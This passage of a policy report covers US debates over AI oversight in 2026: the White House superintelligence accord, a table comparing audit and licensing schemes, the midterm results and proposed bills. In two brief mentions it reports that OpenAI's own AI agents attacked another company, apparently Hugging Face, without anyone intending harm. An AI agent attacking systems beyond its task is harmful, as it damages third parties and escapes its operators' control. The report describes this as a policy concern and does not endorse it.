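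An advocate of permissionless innovation can easily accept the first step, because Thierer himself thinks precaution can be wise when companies choose it. The second step is harder to accept because competitors who agree to slow their work resemble a cartel. In 2023, Marc Andreessen accused the industry of wanting one. The companies would probably need some protection from antitrust law, so even a voluntary slowdown might require the government's permission.

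Each side's position fits its commercial interests. Anthropic and OpenAI could keep their lead if everyone slowed down together, while Meta has more to gain from catching up. OpenAI also had new evidence, since its own agents had attacked another company two months earlier. Outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered.

Trump rejected new guardrails, telling Axios that the only one AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". This position makes safety depend on one person's discretion, which is close to what Ball and Londoño objected to in the informal review.

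On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. According to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*, Trump then chose Jay Clayton, a former US attorney, to lead a Super Intelligence Force, which is to plan responses to AI-enabled threats.

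Like the kind of plan Ball favours, the accord uses an outside auditor, but it involves no certification and has no legal backing. The table compares the schemes on offer by the end of 2026.

| Scheme | Who checks | Against what | Can officials block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June order, as written | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | Cyber and other national security dangers | No |
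| June review, as critics describe it | The White House and the Commerce Department | No published standard | Yes, by pressure or export controls |
| Ball's plan | Private auditors with a government certificate | The company's own published plan | No |
| White House accord | An external auditor | The company's internal controls | No |
| California's SB 813 | Independent verification organisations | State law, if the company takes part | No |
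| Sanders-Casar bill | A new federal department | A ban on superintelligence and a pause on development | Yes |

### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. Casar, one of the ban bill's two sponsors, called the result an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake" (Newsroom America, *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms*, 2026). That overstates what voters said. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* cites an October poll in which fewer than 1% of voters named AI and data centres as the most important issue in their vote for Congress, though more than half of voters in Ohio, Texas and Mississippi called it a crucial or major factor.

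Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects a law within months that would require testing and approval of the most powerful models. Ball, Thierer and Cato all reject this kind of licensing. Hashim also notes that the industry's political funds have done poorly. Leading the Future, which Andreessen Horowitz helped to finance, lost in South Carolina, the only competitive race it had entered. The firm's spending shows which candidates it preferred, but not what it now thinks about catastrophic risk.

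Such a law would be difficult to pass. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) counted 55 Democratic senators and 256 representatives while a few races were still open. On that count, Democrats would need five Republican senators to end a filibuster, and 12 Republican senators and 34 Republican representatives to override a veto. Trump might still sign a bill, and Hashim thinks the defeat makes that more likely, but Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* describes him as strongly opposed to pacing and to any binding AI rules.

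Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, sees two possible majorities in *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026). Progressive Democrats could join populist Republicans to constrain the pace of AI, or moderates in both parties could cooperate to speed up its adoption. Private verification would fit more naturally with the second group. In June, Ball thought a bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan came closest to his plan.

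Other Democratic proposals are stricter than his. According to The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, Senator Maria Cantwell wants independent audits before a model is released and enforceable standards from a federal agency. Auditors would not have to rely on each company's promises, but a failed audit might keep a model off the market.

Trahan has also drafted a bill that would let victims sue a developer when an AI system does something that would be unlawful if a person did it. It would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, where nobody meant any harm. Because the bill provides a remedy after the harm, an advocate who prefers lawsuits to licences has a reason to support it, though Ball says he despises having judges and juries second-guess how companies design their algorithms.

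Cato would prefer that Congress address narrower problems, and in its post-election article it suggests a federal privacy law and limits on surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. It also warns that state AI safety laws would in practice bind developers nationwide. The election leaves the informal review in place. Jones Walker notes in *AI After The Midterms* (2026) that the June order never needed a vote in Congress and that losing the midterms doesn't rescind it.
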